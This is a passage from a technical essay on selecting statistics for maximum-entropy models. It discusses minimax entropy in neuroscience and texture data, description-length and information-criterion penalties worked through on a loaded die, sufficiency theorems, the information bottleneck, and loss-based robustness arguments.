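*Quantifying the compressibility of the human brain* (Weaver, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2025) applied the greedy search to data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indicator of brain activity. Scans of 99 healthy adults, at rest and during seven tasks, were combined, and the cortex was divided into 100 regions. The candidate statistics were the covariances between regions, and the maximum-entropy model for any set of them is a multivariate normal distribution.

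Constraining 1.4% of the covariances achieved half of the possible reduction in entropy, and constraining 9% achieved 90%. With 10% of the covariances constrained, the model closely reproduced the rest. Models constrained by the same number of randomly chosen covariances missed most of the structure.

The strongest correlations were not the best set because some of them nearly followed from others, as the third spin product did. If region 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with region 2 and 0.8 with region 3, a model constrained to match both predicts a correlation of 0.72 between regions 2 and 3. If the data also show 0.72, adding that correlation as a constraint leaves the entropy unchanged. Constraining a correlation of only 0.3 between region 1 and a fourth, still unconnected region would lower the entropy by 0.047 nats. Weaver and colleagues found that strong correlations tend to form tight,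 redundant clusters, while most of the chosen correlations linked different functional systems of the brain.

The model's reproduction of the other 90% of covariances is a weaker test than it sounds, because the search used all of them to calculate the candidates' gains and chose its 10% so that the model would lie close to the full set. The result shows that a short description exists, which was not guaranteed, but it does not show that the model can predict data the search never used.

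Individual neurons are harder to model because there are so many pairs. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (Lynn, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applied the tree method to 1,485 neurons in the hippocampus of a mouse running through a virtual environment. Each neuron was either active or silent in each of about 70,000 video frames. The best tree removed more than 50 times as much entropy as a random tree, and over twice as much as a tree that connected neurons by physical distance.

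In *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops*, Carcamo and Lynn (2024) extended the exact calculations to some networks with loops. They analysed 45 recordings from the mouse visual system, each of about 10,000 neurons. Their networks can include about twice as many correlations as a tree.

| Data | Share of correlations in the model | Entropy removed | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
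| Human fMRI | 10% | over 90% | what all the covariances would remove |
| Mouse hippocampus, best tree | 0.1% | 14.4% | entropy of independent neurons |
| Mouse visual system, best tree | 0.02% | 9% | entropy of independent neurons |
| Mouse visual system, best network with loops | 0.04% | 11% | entropy of independent neurons |

For the visual neurons, random trees and random loopy networks barely lowered the entropy. The choice of correlations therefore matters a great deal when the model can include only one in several thousand.

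The last column of the table matters when comparing the studies. A normal distribution that matched every covariance would score 100% on the fMRI measure even if the real activity were far from normal, so the fMRI figure doesn't measure patterns that covariances miss. The neuron figures compare the reduction in entropy with all the randomness in the population, much of which no model could remove. Since nobody knows the true entropy of 10,000 neurons, 11% could be most of the structure a model could capture or a small part of it.

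Lynn and colleagues also checked their tree against a quantity it did not constrain, the number of neurons active at once. If the neurons were independent, this number would follow a narrow bell curve, but the real population had many more moments of mass activity and mass silence. The tree captured most of this difference, but it underestimated the strength of weak and negative correlations, which make up the vast majority of pairs. An analyst who cared about how neurons suppress one another would want different statistics, even if they gave a higher entropy.

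### Six filters for fur

Zhu and colleagues originally developed the principle for textures, where the aim is to generate new pictures that look like a given material. They describe a picture with filters, each of which calculates a number at every point from the surrounding pixels, such as how strongly those pixels resemble stripes at a certain angle. The constrained statistic is the histogram of each filter's numbers over the whole picture.

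In an example that Carcamo and colleagues take from Zhu, Wu and Mumford's *FRAME* (1996), the model for a picture of animal fur produces random noise when it has no filters. Each added filter brings the samples closer to the original, and six are enough to reproduce the texture. The 1997 paper compared the filters by a different criterion and chose seven. Each filter imposes more than one constraint, so six filters with 32 histogram bins each have nearly 200 multipliers.

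The 1997 paper's table of gains also shows why the greedy search lacks a general guarantee. At the start, a filter for stripes at 120 degrees had an estimated gain of 19. After the search added a filter that responds to small spots, the stripe filter's estimated gain rose to 1,146, and the search chose it second. These values are approximate, but the 63% guarantee requires gains to shrink as filters are added, and this one rose sharply.

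Nobody knows the true entropy of fur, so the test of success was whether the generated pictures looked right. The method also did well on this test with mud and cheetah skin, although the cheetah samples lost the original's gradual change from dark to light. The model used the same statistics across the whole image, so no choice of filters could have reproduced this change.

### Someone still has to write the list

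Given a list of candidate statistics and the number to choose, the minimax entropy principle defines the best set as the one whose maximum-entropy model has the lowest entropy. Under this criterion, a strong statistic can be redundant if it adds little to the others in the set. The analyst may not be able to find the best set, but can still compare any two proposed sets by the entropy of their models.

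Choosing statistics by lowest entropy requires a list of candidates, which must come from another source. Zhu and colleagues took most of their filters from neurophysiological research on early vision, and admitted that nobody understood how to design such a set in general. For pictures made of repeated circles or crosses, they supplied a filter of the same shape. The model then generated circles and crosses, but they had already identified the pattern when they chose the filter. This is circularity by concept, which cannot be detected from a low entropy. They judged that two pictures of woven cloth would need far more sophisticated statistics than any they had used.

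Allowing every possible statistic as a candidate makes the search circular. Carcamo and colleagues point out that if any function of the state is allowed, the model with the lowest entropy is the one that copies the observed frequencies, and a single statistic, the logarithm of those frequencies, is enough to produce it. Della Pietra and colleagues describe a similar failure in which each training example gets its own statistic. The model then fits those examples almost perfectly but is useless for any others.

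One way to restrict the list is to require the same statistics to work for many distributions. Carcamo and colleagues do this with handwritten sixes and nines, treating each image as a distribution of ink over pixels. All the images share two statistics, but each has its own pair of multipliers. The restriction would have no effect if there were as many statistics as images, because the logarithm of each image could then be one of the statistics.

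Limiting the number of statistics is not a reliable restriction either. Suppose each candidate is a weighted sum $\sum_i w_ix_i$ of two-valued variables, and the search can choose the weights to minimise the entropy. Carcamo and colleagues show that the best single statistic of this form reproduces the average of every variable. For 10,000 neurons, one constraint would reproduce all 10,000 averages, because the weights hold the information about them. A neural network that learns its own statistics has the same freedom, usually with many more weights.

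## Charging for the number and choice of constraints

Choosing statistics by lowest entropy favours long lists, because an extra constraint can never raise the maximum entropy and sampling noise nearly always lowers it a little. In a large sample of $N$ observations, a useless constraint lowers the maximum entropy by about $1/(2N)$ nats on average.

To correct this bias, *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (Pandey and Dukkipati, 2012) penalises the constraints in the same unit as the fit, the number of nats needed to transmit the data.

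### The price of fitting

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a record $x$ of $N$ observations. The ideal code length is $N H(p_x)$ under $p_x$, the maximum-entropy distribution with the record's own averages. But the receiver doesn't know those averages in advance, and no single code can be this short for every record. Each possible record $y$ gets a model fitted to itself, so the probabilities $e^{-NH(p_y)}$ that correspond to these lengths add up to more than 1 over all records.

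Dividing each probability by the total gives a valid code, the normalized maximum likelihood code. Its length is

$$L(x)=N H(p_x)+\log\sum_y e^{-N H(p_y)}.$$

The second term, the model's complexity, is the same for every record and grows with the model's ability to fit records of all sorts. For 100 tosses of a die and a model that constrains only the frequency of six, the sum is 13.2, so this term adds 2.6 nats to the code length.

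If all the candidate models are equally complex, the second term does not affect their ranking, and the model with the lowest entropy has the shortest code. Pandey and Dukkipati conclude that minimax entropy is the special case of description length in which the complexities are equal.

For large $N$ and $k$ independent constraints, the complexity is approximately

$$\frac{k}{2}\log\frac{N}{2\pi}+c,\qquad c=\log\int\sqrt{\det J(\lambda)}\;d\lambda,$$

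where $J$ is the covariance matrix of the statistics. The sampling error of a multiplier shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so the data can distinguish about $\sqrt N$ values of it, and naming one of them costs $\tfrac12\log N$ nats. Dropping the terms that don't grow with $N$ leaves a simple rule: choose the constraints that minimise

$$N H+\frac{k}{2}\log N.$$

Bayesian model selection leads to the same penalty. It averages the probability of the record over all values of the multipliers, weighted by a prior, instead of taking the best fit. *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* (Beretta, Battistin and colleagues, 2017) shows that for large samples the logarithm of this average is the best-fit log-likelihood minus $\frac k2\log\frac{N}{2\pi}$ and minus a term that depends on the prior. Under Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\det J}$, that term equals $c$.

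### Pricing the loaded die

The record of 100 tosses, with ten of each face from 1 to 5 and fifty sixes, gives the following costs in nats.

| Averages constrained | $k$ | $N H$ | $N H+\frac k2\log N$ | With $\frac k2\log\frac{N}{2\pi}+c$ instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 179.2 | 179.2 | 179.2 |
| Number of spots | 1 | 161.4 | 163.7 | 164.5 |
| Frequency of six | 1 | 149.8 | 152.1 | 152.3 |
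| All five free frequencies | 5 | 149.8 | 161.3 | 159.4 |

Constraining only the frequency of six gives the same maximum entropy as constraining all five frequencies. The single constraint therefore scores better by 9.2 nats, the penalty for the other four. The full set still scores better than the mean alone, because its improvement in fit exceeds the penalty for its four extra constraints.

The last column shows that two models with one constraint each need not be equally complex. The value of $c$ is 1.71 for the number of spots and 1.14 for the frequency of six, so the family of ramps can fit slightly more records. Minimax entropy doesn't account for this difference of 0.57 nats. The difference doesn't matter here, because the entropies differ by 11.6 nats over the record, but it could matter if the entropies were closer.

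### Naming the statistic

The totals in the table include the nats needed to send the frequency of six, but not those needed to send the choice of sixes. If the analyst chose sixes after noticing them in the record, the receiver must also be told which group of faces the constraint applies to. There are 31 ways to split six faces into two groups, and a code that treats them equally needs $\log 31=3.4$ nats to name one. This raises the total from 152.1 to 155.5 nats, but the frequency of six still has the lowest total.

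This might not hold for a shorter record. Suppose the record has 20 tosses in the same proportions, and the sender and receiver agreed beforehand that the number of spots is the default statistic, so it doesn't have to be named.

| Model for 20 tosses | Statistic named free | Split named at 3.4 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of spots | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| Frequency of six | 31.5 | 34.9 |

The choice of model now depends on the code for statistics. An analyst who gives the mean and all 31 splits equal weight adds the same length to every model's description and picks the frequency of six. One who regards the mean as the natural default picks the mean. A third, who knows that cheats usually load dice to show sixes, might give that split half the total weight, so that naming it takes only 0.7 nats. The 20 tosses can't decide between these codes, because each code depends on what the analyst believed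 about dice beforehand.

More tosses do settle the choice of constraint if the list is fixed. Constraining the frequency of six gains 0.116 nats per toss over constraining the mean, so the gain exceeds a 3.4-nat charge after about 30 tosses. The list must also be short enough for the number of tosses. Over 100 tosses, the simple formula gives the frequency of six a lower total than all five frequencies as long as its naming charge is below 9.2 nats, which corresponds to a list of 10,000 equally weighted statistics. Under the fuller formula in the last column of the first table, the limit is only about 1,200.

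Counting the nats needed to describe the statistic also removes the advantage of choosing $\log p$, which can reproduce any distribution $p$ with a single constraint. A function on six faces has six values, but shifting or rescaling it leaves the exponential family unchanged, so four numbers describe it. Encoding each to the precision that 100 tosses support takes about 2.3 nats. The four numbers add the missing 9.2 nats, bringing the total for the supposedly one-constraint model to 161.3 nats, the same as for constraining all five independent frequencies.

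Pandey and Dukkipati's own test shows how large the omitted charge can be. They used the activity of single genes to encode which of two forms of leukaemia each of 38 patients had. The diagnoses take 24.99 nats to encode without any gene and 8.35 with the best one. But the data contain 7,129 genes, and naming one of them requires another 8.9 nats if all are equally likely in advance. This brings the total to 17.2 nats, which is still a real saving but less than half as large as the one calculated without the charge.

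### Whether pairwise models are simple

Models of neurons and voters often constrain the average of each two-valued variable and the correlation of each pair. People tend to consider these models simple because pairs are the lowest-order interactions. Beretta and colleagues asked whether the models' complexity supports that view.

They considered products of any number of spins. With $n$ spins there are $2^n-1$ such products, and a model may include or omit each one, so there are $2^{2^n-1}$ models. That makes 128 models for three spins, 32,768 for four and about two billion for five.

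The order of a product depends on how someone records the data. Suppose Alice records two judges' votes as $s_1$ and $s_2$, while Bob records the first vote and whether the second judge agreed with it, $s_1s_2$. Alice's pairwise interaction is then a single variable for Bob, and his pairwise interaction is the second judge's vote. Their records contain the same information, so corresponding models must have the same complexity. A longer series of such changes can turn a pairwise interaction into one of any order.

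How tightly the averages restrict each other does affect $c$. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ both average 0.9, then $s_1s_2$ must average at least 0.8. A model with these three statistics has $c=2\log\pi$, whereas a model with three unrelated statistics has $c=3\log\pi$. For a given number of interactions, the simplest models concentrate them on as few spins as possible and leave the rest independent. Pairwise models spread their interactions across all the spins, so they are rather complex.

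Beretta and colleagues connect this to falsifiability. A model that confines its interactions to one group of spins predicts that the other spins are independent of that group, which is easy to test. A fully connected pairwise model can fit most samples reasonably well by adjusting its multipliers, and they conjecture that this explains its success with data from neurons and voters. I find the conjecture plausible, though $c$ is only part of the penalty. For four spins, a model that constrains all 15 products has $c=0.63$ and one that constrains only the four individual averages has $c=4.58$, but with 100 observations their full penalties are 21.4 and 10.1 nats, respectively.

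In the three-spin example used to illustrate minimax entropy, this geometry keeps the penalty for adding the third product relatively small. The other two products restrict its average so much that adding it leaves $c$ unchanged. The product still adds $\frac12\log\frac{N}{2\pi}$ to the penalty and gains only 0.0018 nats per observation, so the gain exceeds the added penalty only after about 1,500 observations.

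The same work suggests a fair test of whether interactions really are pairwise. Changing the variables as Bob did turns a pairwise model into another with the same number of interactions and the same complexity, so the two models' fits can be compared without a penalty. If the pairwise model fits better than its many transformed counterparts, the preference for pairwise interactions comes from the data.

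### Recovering statistics from groups of states

Comparing every spin model is infeasible for more than a handful of spins. Gresele and Marsili (2018), in *On Maximum Entropy and Inference*, avoid this comparison by first using Bayesian selection to choose among models that divide the states into groups and give every state within a group equal probability. This selection is manageable because the best grouping always puts together states that occur about equally often.

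Gresele and Marsili derive the statistics after choosing the model. They write the logarithm of the model's probabilities, which is a function of the state, as a weighted sum of products of spins. They then use singular value decomposition, a matrix technique, to extract the few combinations of products that vary between groups. These combinations are sufficient statistics for the chosen model, and the maximum-entropy distribution that matches their averages reproduces it. The number of combinations depends on how many groups the data can distinguish, not on how many products someone listed.

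If the data come from two spins whose only interaction is $s_1s_2$, a large enough sample separates the aligned states from the others. The method then gives both single-spin terms a multiplier of zero and recovers the right model. For four spins with equal interactions between all pairs, the grouping rules out every product of one or three spins but not the product of all four, so two of the 32,768 models remain. When no state occurs more than once, the best grouping generally puts all states together and the method infers no interactions.

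Applied to the loaded die, the grouping step would put faces 1 to 5 together and leave the six alone, making the frequency of six the constraint without anybody proposing it. But the method can only choose among the 203 ways to group six faces. No grouping simplifies a ramp, which gives every face a different probability, so a die with a true ramp would need all five frequencies even though one number describes it. Gresele and Marsili also note that the best grouping depends on the prior.

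Gresele and Marsili tried the method on 895 decisions by the nine judges of the US Supreme Court. Nine votes have 512 possible patterns, many of which never occurred, and using all 18 singular values gave unstable multipliers. Keeping only the largest few singular values stabilised the multipliers. Most of the 15 strongest interactions were then pairwise, but some involved four judges. In artificial data from a pairwise model, the 19 strongest interactions were all pairwise, so they conjecture that the four-judge interactions are real.

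The evidence is suggestive at best, because the artificial judges all influenced each other equally, while the real ones formed liberal and conservative clusters. A pairwise model with unequal interactions would have been a closer comparison.

*Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) warns that when data are scarce, Bayesian selection may give the true model a negligible probability and favour models with fewer parameters. The selected statistics are those the sample can support, which may be fewer than the true model includes.

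### Tests and information criteria

The minimised quantity $NH+\frac k2\log N$ is half of the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Minimising Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is equivalent to minimising $NH+k$, which adds one nat per constraint whatever the sample size.

Loukas and Chung derive AIC, BIC and a test for adding constraints from the entropies of constrained models. Their chi-squared rule for entropy gaps applies again, with one degree of freedom for each added constraint. AIC accepts a useless constraint about 16% of the time, however large the sample, because that is how often such a constraint lowers $NH$ by more than one nat. BIC accepts one about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.02% with a million.

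They compared the methods on simulated data from five two-valued spins with a known set of interactions, including two that each involved three spins. There were 7,580 candidate structures. As the samples grew, BIC and the tests eventually identified the true structure every time, while AIC continued to add false interactions. In small samples AIC found more of the true interactions, so an analyst who is more concerned about missing true interactions than adding false ones could reasonably prefer it.

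Loukas and Chung's tests also need a threshold, which they shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They found that any threshold shrinking at least that fast gives the same behaviour in the limit, which leaves much freedom in choosing one for a finite sample. *Model Selection in the World of Maximum Entropy* (2022) acknowledges that the threshold may depend on the modeller's objectives. Its example uses 229,939 records of intensive-care patients with COVID-19, described by age, sex, country and wave of the pandemic. The tests kept three pairwise associations and one three-way effect, and BIC chose the same structure. With only 36 possible states and so many records, the choice of threshold or penalty hardly mattered.

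The criteria disagree about the proposed chip in Wolf's die. Adding a constraint for the chip to the two for the spots and the long axis reduces $NH$ by about 4.5 nats over 20,000 throws. AIC's penalty is one nat, so it accepts the constraint, as does an ordinary significance test, with a p-value of about 0.3%. BIC's penalty is 4.95 nats, so it narrowly rejects the constraint. Loukas and Chung's test also rejects the constraint, because its threshold for this comparison is 0.025%. Since the analyst chose among four pairs of opposite corners, specifying the pair adds another 1.4 nats to the penalty, which makes BIC's rejection less marginal.

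These criteria assume Shannon's entropy. For systems with long-range interactions, some physicists use generalised entropies with an adjustable parameter $q$, and must then decide what kind of average to constrain. Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2021), in *Constraint choice and model selection in the generalized maximum entropy principle*, show that maximum likelihood leads to $q$-generalised averages, computed from probabilities raised to the power $q$. The fitted log-likelihood again equals minus the entropy, so it can be used to compare models. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), they later required that nobody should be able to infer $q$ from a uniform distribution, because such data are completely uninformative. Their results help fix the form of the average and the value of $q$, but the modeller must still choose the function to average.

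### Relaxing constraints to intervals

An analyst can also keep the whole list of statistics and give each one a tolerance $\beta_j$, as in the earlier example of ten tosses:

$$\big|\langle f_j\rangle-\bar f_j\big|\le\beta_j.$$

Finding the maximum-entropy distribution under these conditions is equivalent to minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_i\log p_\lambda(x_i)+\sum_j\beta_j|\lambda_j|$$

over the exponential family. The second sum is known as an L1 penalty. If a statistic's average lies strictly inside its interval without any help, its multiplier is zero and the statistic drops out of the model. Otherwise the model moves just far enough to reach the edge of the interval.

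In the loaded-die example, suppose the list contains the frequencies of all six faces, each with a tolerance of 0.05, which is about one standard error for the frequency of six. The solution assigns probability 0.45 to a six and 0.11 to each other face. Only the frequency of six has a nonzero multiplier, so the method selects the right statistic from the list but shrinks its effect.

The number of spots can also be added to the list. The model above averages 4.35 spots, whereas the record averages 4.5. The number of spots stays out of the model if its tolerance is 0.18, which is one standard error for this average, but enters if its tolerance is 0.05, the same as for the faces. The tolerances therefore help determine which statistics enter the model, as the naming code did. Measuring a statistic in different units also changes the answer unless its tolerance is rescaled to match.

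*The Maximum Entropy Relaxation Path* (Dubiner, Gavish and Singer, 2013) studies the case in which every frequency has the same tolerance. It computes the solutions for all tolerances at once and shows that a separate validation sample reduces the choice to a small number of them. The validation sample replaces a formula that penalises the number and choice of constraints, but some observations must be held back from fitting.

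A long list of constraints needs only slightly wider tolerances than a short one. For statistics between 0 and 1 and 100 observations, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a tolerance of 0.19 covers the sampling errors of 31 statistics at once with 95% confidence, and a tolerance of about 0.25 covers those of 10,000. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2004), in *Performance Guarantees for Regularized Maximum Entropy Density Estimation*, use this kind of bound to prove that the relaxed model comes close to the best one available, with a gap that depends only moderately on the number of statistics. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, extend the guarantees to several other penalties and apply the method to mapping where species live.

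Even the best available model is built only from the listed statistics. If the list for the loaded die contains only the number of spots, more tosses and narrower tolerances will bring the model closer to the ramp, not to the die's actual frequencies.

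## Choosing statistics by what the model must predict

Penalties and tolerances help a modeller choose among statistics already listed. A modeller who knows the model's purpose may instead be able to derive the statistics from the quantity it must predict or the loss from a wrong prediction. Other writers derive them from a symmetry, such as invariance to a change of units. A theorem from the 1930s seems to require even weaker assumptions, because it derives the exponential form from the existence of a short summary of the data.

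### What a short summary implies

Suppose $N$ independent draws come from one member of a family of distributions $p_\theta(x)$, and an analyst wants to estimate $\theta$. A summary $T$ of the sample is sufficient for $\theta$ if the log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i\log p_\theta(x_i)=u(\theta,T)+v(x_1,\dots,x_N).$$

Only $u$ involves $\theta$, so two samples with the same summary support the same conclusions about $\theta$. For dice with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda x}$, the total number of spots is sufficient for $\lambda$. Gayen and Kumar (2022) give an interpretation of sufficiency in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*. Someone who knows only that 100 tosses totalled 450 could pick a sequence at random from all those with that total, and it would be as informative about $\lambda$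 as the real one.

The whole sample is always sufficient, but it gets longer as $N$ grows. Georges Darmois in 1935, and Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman about a year later, worked out when a summary can stay the same size. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The draws are independent and come from the same distribution.
- Every member of the family has the same support, meaning the same set of possible values.
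- The summary consists of $s$ numbers that vary smoothly with the data, and $s$ stays fixed however large $N$ becomes.

If a continuous family meets these conditions, it is an exponential family with at most $s$ statistics.

The proof is short for a summary of one number and a sample of two draws. Fix a reference value $\theta_0$ and let $g_\theta(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_{\theta_0}(x)$. Subtracting the log-likelihood at $\theta_0$ from the one at $\theta$ removes $v$, so for some function $U_\theta$,

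$$g_\theta(x_1)+g_\theta(x_2)=U_\theta\big(T(x_1,x_2)\big).$$

Differentiate with respect to $x_1$, then with respect to $x_2$, and divide. The derivative of $U_\theta$ cancels:

$$\frac{g_\theta'(x_1)}{g_\theta'(x_2)}=\frac{\partial T/\partial x_1}{\partial T/\partial x_2}.$$

The right-hand side does not involve $\theta$, so the left-hand side must be the same for every $\theta$. Let $f$ be $g_\theta$ for one particular $\theta$. Then

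$$\frac{g_\theta'(x_1)}{f'(x_1)}=\frac{g_\theta'(x_2)}{f'(x_2)}.$$

One side depends only on $x_1$ and the other only on $x_2$, so both equal a number $w(\theta)$. Integrating gives $g_\theta(x)=w(\theta)f(x)+c(\theta)$, and therefore

$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta_0}(x)\,e^{w(\theta)f(x)+c(\theta)}.$$

This is an exponential family with the single statistic $f$ and reference measure $p_{\theta_0}$. The sketch assumes that none of the derivatives in the denominators is zero. If the summary has $s$ numbers and there are more than $s$ draws, the same reasoning gives at most $s$ independent functions.

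The theorem can fail when its conditions are not met. One condition is that the support must not depend on the parameter. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and an unknown $\theta$, the support changes with $\theta$, and the largest observation is sufficient for any $N$ even though the family is not exponential. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys left this condition out of his statement of the theorem. The version in *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) requires the statistic to be locally Lipschitz, which limits how fast it can change. Without such a condition, an analyst could interleave the digits of all $N$ observations into one long decimal and call that a one-number summary. The theorem also assumes independence, although a generalised version for networks of variables appears in arguments about natural abstractions.

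The theorem does not rule out any family of distributions for a die, because the counts of the six faces are always a fixed-size summary of the rolls.

Even for continuous quantities, the theorem does not determine which summary to use. If $x$ is positive, the sum of the observations is sufficient for exponential distributions, and the sum of their squares is sufficient for half-normal distributions. The gamma family needs both the sum of the observations and the sum of their logarithms. All of these families meet the theorem's conditions, so an analyst who knows only that a short summary exists cannot choose between them.

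Shalizi complains in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that maximum entropy only ever produces exponential families, although many distributions in practice belong to none. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) notes that, by the theorem, any sufficient statistic for other models of independent data grows with the sample. Asking whether a short sufficient summary exists is therefore almost the same as asking whether the family is exponential, and an analyst needs a separate reason to believe either. Limited storage may force someone to keep only a few totals, but it does not make those totals sufficient.

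### Naming a target

Sufficiency for $\theta$ presupposes a family. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek instead asked for a summary that keeps information about a second variable $y$, which the modeller names. Their *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999) looks for a summary $t$ of the state $x$ that minimises

$$I(x;t)-\beta\,I(t;y).$$

The first term is how much the summary retains about $x$, and the second rewards what it reveals about $y$. The modeller sets the exchange rate $\beta$. The solution assigns states to summaries with probabilities

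$$p(t\mid x)\;\propto\;p(t)\,\exp\!\Big(-\beta\,D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid t)\big)\Big).$$

A state $x$ matters only through $p(y\mid x)$, the probabilities it implies for the target $y$. As $\beta$ grows, the summary approaches the coarsest one sufficient for $y$, which merges two states exactly when they imply the same probabilities.

Suppose a player rolls a fair die and then wins a prize with probability 10% after a 1, 2 or 3, 50% after a 4, and 90% after a 5 or 6. For predicting the prize, the six faces form three groups. Recording the group retains 1.011 nats about the face and gives 0.298 nats about the prize. Merging the 4 with the lower faces reduces these amounts to 0.637 and 0.242. If the modeller considers only fixed groupings like these, keeping the 4 separate is worthwhile when $\beta$ exceeds about 6.75. If the prize depended only on whether the face was odd or even, the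 groups would be the odd faces and the even faces.

The bottleneck produces groups of states, whereas a maximum-entropy model needs statistics to average. Amir Globerson and Tishby supplied these in *Sufficient Dimensionality Reduction* (2003). For any candidate statistics $\phi(x)$, they consider every joint distribution $\tilde p(x,y)$ that has the true frequencies of $x$ and of $y$, and the true average of $\phi$ for each value of $y$. The least informative of these distributions shows how much the averages guarantee about the target. The best statistics make this guarantee as large as possible:

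$$\max_\phi\;\min_{\tilde p}\;I_{\tilde p}(x;y).$$

The inner problem again has an exponential solution,

$$\tilde p(x,y)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_k\phi_k(x)\psi_k(y)+A(x)+B(y)\Big),$$

in which the $\psi_k(y)$ are multipliers that vary with the target, while $A$ and $B$ keep the two sets of frequencies correct.

For example, suppose a cheat picks either a fair die or the loaded die that shows a six half the time, with equal probability. The model must predict which die is in use, and one toss carries 0.065 nats of information about that. Knowing the frequency of six for each die guarantees all 0.065 nats, while knowing the average number of spots, 3.5 for the fair die and 4.5 for the loaded one, guarantees only 0.038.

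This is minimax entropy with a target added. Since the frequencies of $x$ and $y$ are fixed, the least informative joint distribution is also the one with the highest entropy. But capturing structure in $x$ alone no longer makes a statistic worth adding. For example, the asterisk that the spelling search added would have had no value if the target had been whether a text was English or French and both files had contained the same number of asterisks.

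With only two dice, a single statistic is always enough, because the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities can serve as $\phi$. This is the $\log p$ construction again. The claim that one statistic suffices can fail only with three or more dice.

A modeller can often name the target before seeing any data. For example, a doctor who wants to predict whether patients will recover has a good reason to choose recovery as $y$. But the method also needs the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$, or a sample from it, so someone must already have recorded the target. If that target is the concept to be explained, the argument is circular by concept, as with the cat detector.

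### Choosing a loss

A model's purpose may also determine how much a mistake matters. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025) notes that statisticians value exponential families for robustness as well as sufficiency. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) develops the robustness argument as a game.

A decision maker announces a distribution $q$, and an imaginary opponent, Nature, chooses the true distribution $P$ from a set $\Gamma$ that both players know. A state $x$ is then drawn from $P$, and the decision maker loses $-\log q(x)$. If $\Gamma$ is closed and convex, the decision maker minimizes the worst-case expected loss by announcing the maximum-entropy member of $\Gamma$.

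The reason is simple when $\Gamma$ contains every distribution with given averages. If $p^*$ is the maximum-entropy distribution, the average of $-\log p^*(x)$ is the same under every $P$ in $\Gamma$, as in the proof of the entropy identity, so Nature cannot make the loss worse. Announcing any other distribution gives a higher expected loss if Nature plays $p^*$.

For any die that averages 4.5 spots, predicting with the maximum-entropy ramp of probabilities gives an average log loss of 1.614 nats per toss. Predicting with the loaded die's true frequencies lowers the loss to 1.498 nats when that die is tossed, but raises it to 2.303 nats if the die is replaced by one with the same average that shows only fours and fives.

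Grünwald and Dawid then change the loss. Every loss $L$ has its own entropy, the lowest expected loss available to someone who knows $P$:

$$H(P)=\min_a\,L(P,a).$$

Logarithmic loss gives Shannon's entropy. The Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, gives $1-\sum_x p(x)^2$. A loss of 1 for guessing the wrong face of a die and 0 for guessing the right one gives $1-\max_x p(x)$. Under broad conditions, maximising the entropy that corresponds to the loss is the main step in finding the safest decision. For a die that averages 4.5, maximising each of the three entropies gives a different distribution.

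| Face | Logarithmic loss | Brier score | Right or wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0.25 |

Under the Brier score the probabilities rise in a straight line, so the exponential form depends on the logarithmic loss. (Training a softmax layer involves a choice of loss in the same sense.)

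Grünwald and Dawid warn that the distribution alone may not determine what to do. In the last column, faces 3 to 6 are equally probable, so under that distribution they are equally good guesses. But a player who always guesses six never wins against a die that shows only fours and fives. Guessing 3, 4, 5 and 6 at random with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 wins at least a quarter of the time against every die that averages 4.5.

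The loss can also change which summary of a sample is sufficient. Suppose each observation is the number of heads in two flips of the same coin. The samples (1, 1) and (0, 2) both contain two heads in four flips, so maximum likelihood estimates the chance of heads at 0.5 from either. Gayen and Kumar consider the Cauchy–Schwarz likelihood, which measures the overlap between the observed and predicted frequencies. It also gives 0.5 for the first sample, but 0.30 and 0.70 tie as estimates for the second, so the total number of heads is no longer sufficient.

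Changing the estimation criterion can also reduce the number of statistics needed. Student's distribution with three degrees of freedom is bell-shaped with heavy tails, and estimating its centre and width by ordinary likelihood requires the entire sample. Under one of the criteria that Gayen and Kumar study, the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares are enough. They also prove a version of the theorem for power-law families instead of exponential ones.

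A modeller can usually justify a loss without knowing the answer. Logarithmic loss, for instance, measures the length of a compressed file and the growth of a gambler's capital under some betting schemes. But the loss does not determine the statistics. Grünwald and Dawid take the statistics as given and use them in $\Gamma$ to describe what Nature may choose in the game. If the constraint were that half the tosses are sixes, the same argument would support the other model of the die equally well.

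The guarantee also holds only if Nature's distribution is in $\Gamma$. If 4.5 is a sample average and the die's true average is 4.4, the expected loss of the ramp rises to 1.651 nats. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether people should maximise entropy. They caution that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that the conflict with Bayesian updating also arises for their generalised entropies.

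### Deriving the statistic from a measurement scale

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, proposes that the natural scale of measurement determines which statistic to constrain. Frank and Smith (2010), in *Measurement Invariance, Entropy, and Probability*, compare objects in an office with galaxies. A hand-length ruler measures the office objects well, and equal differences in length are equally informative. The ruler is useless for galaxies, and an astronomer can say only that one is twice as far away as another. Equal ratios are equally informative for galaxies, which makes the logarithm the natural scale. Frank and Smith would constrain the average of $x$ for the office objects and the average of $\ln x$ for the galaxies.

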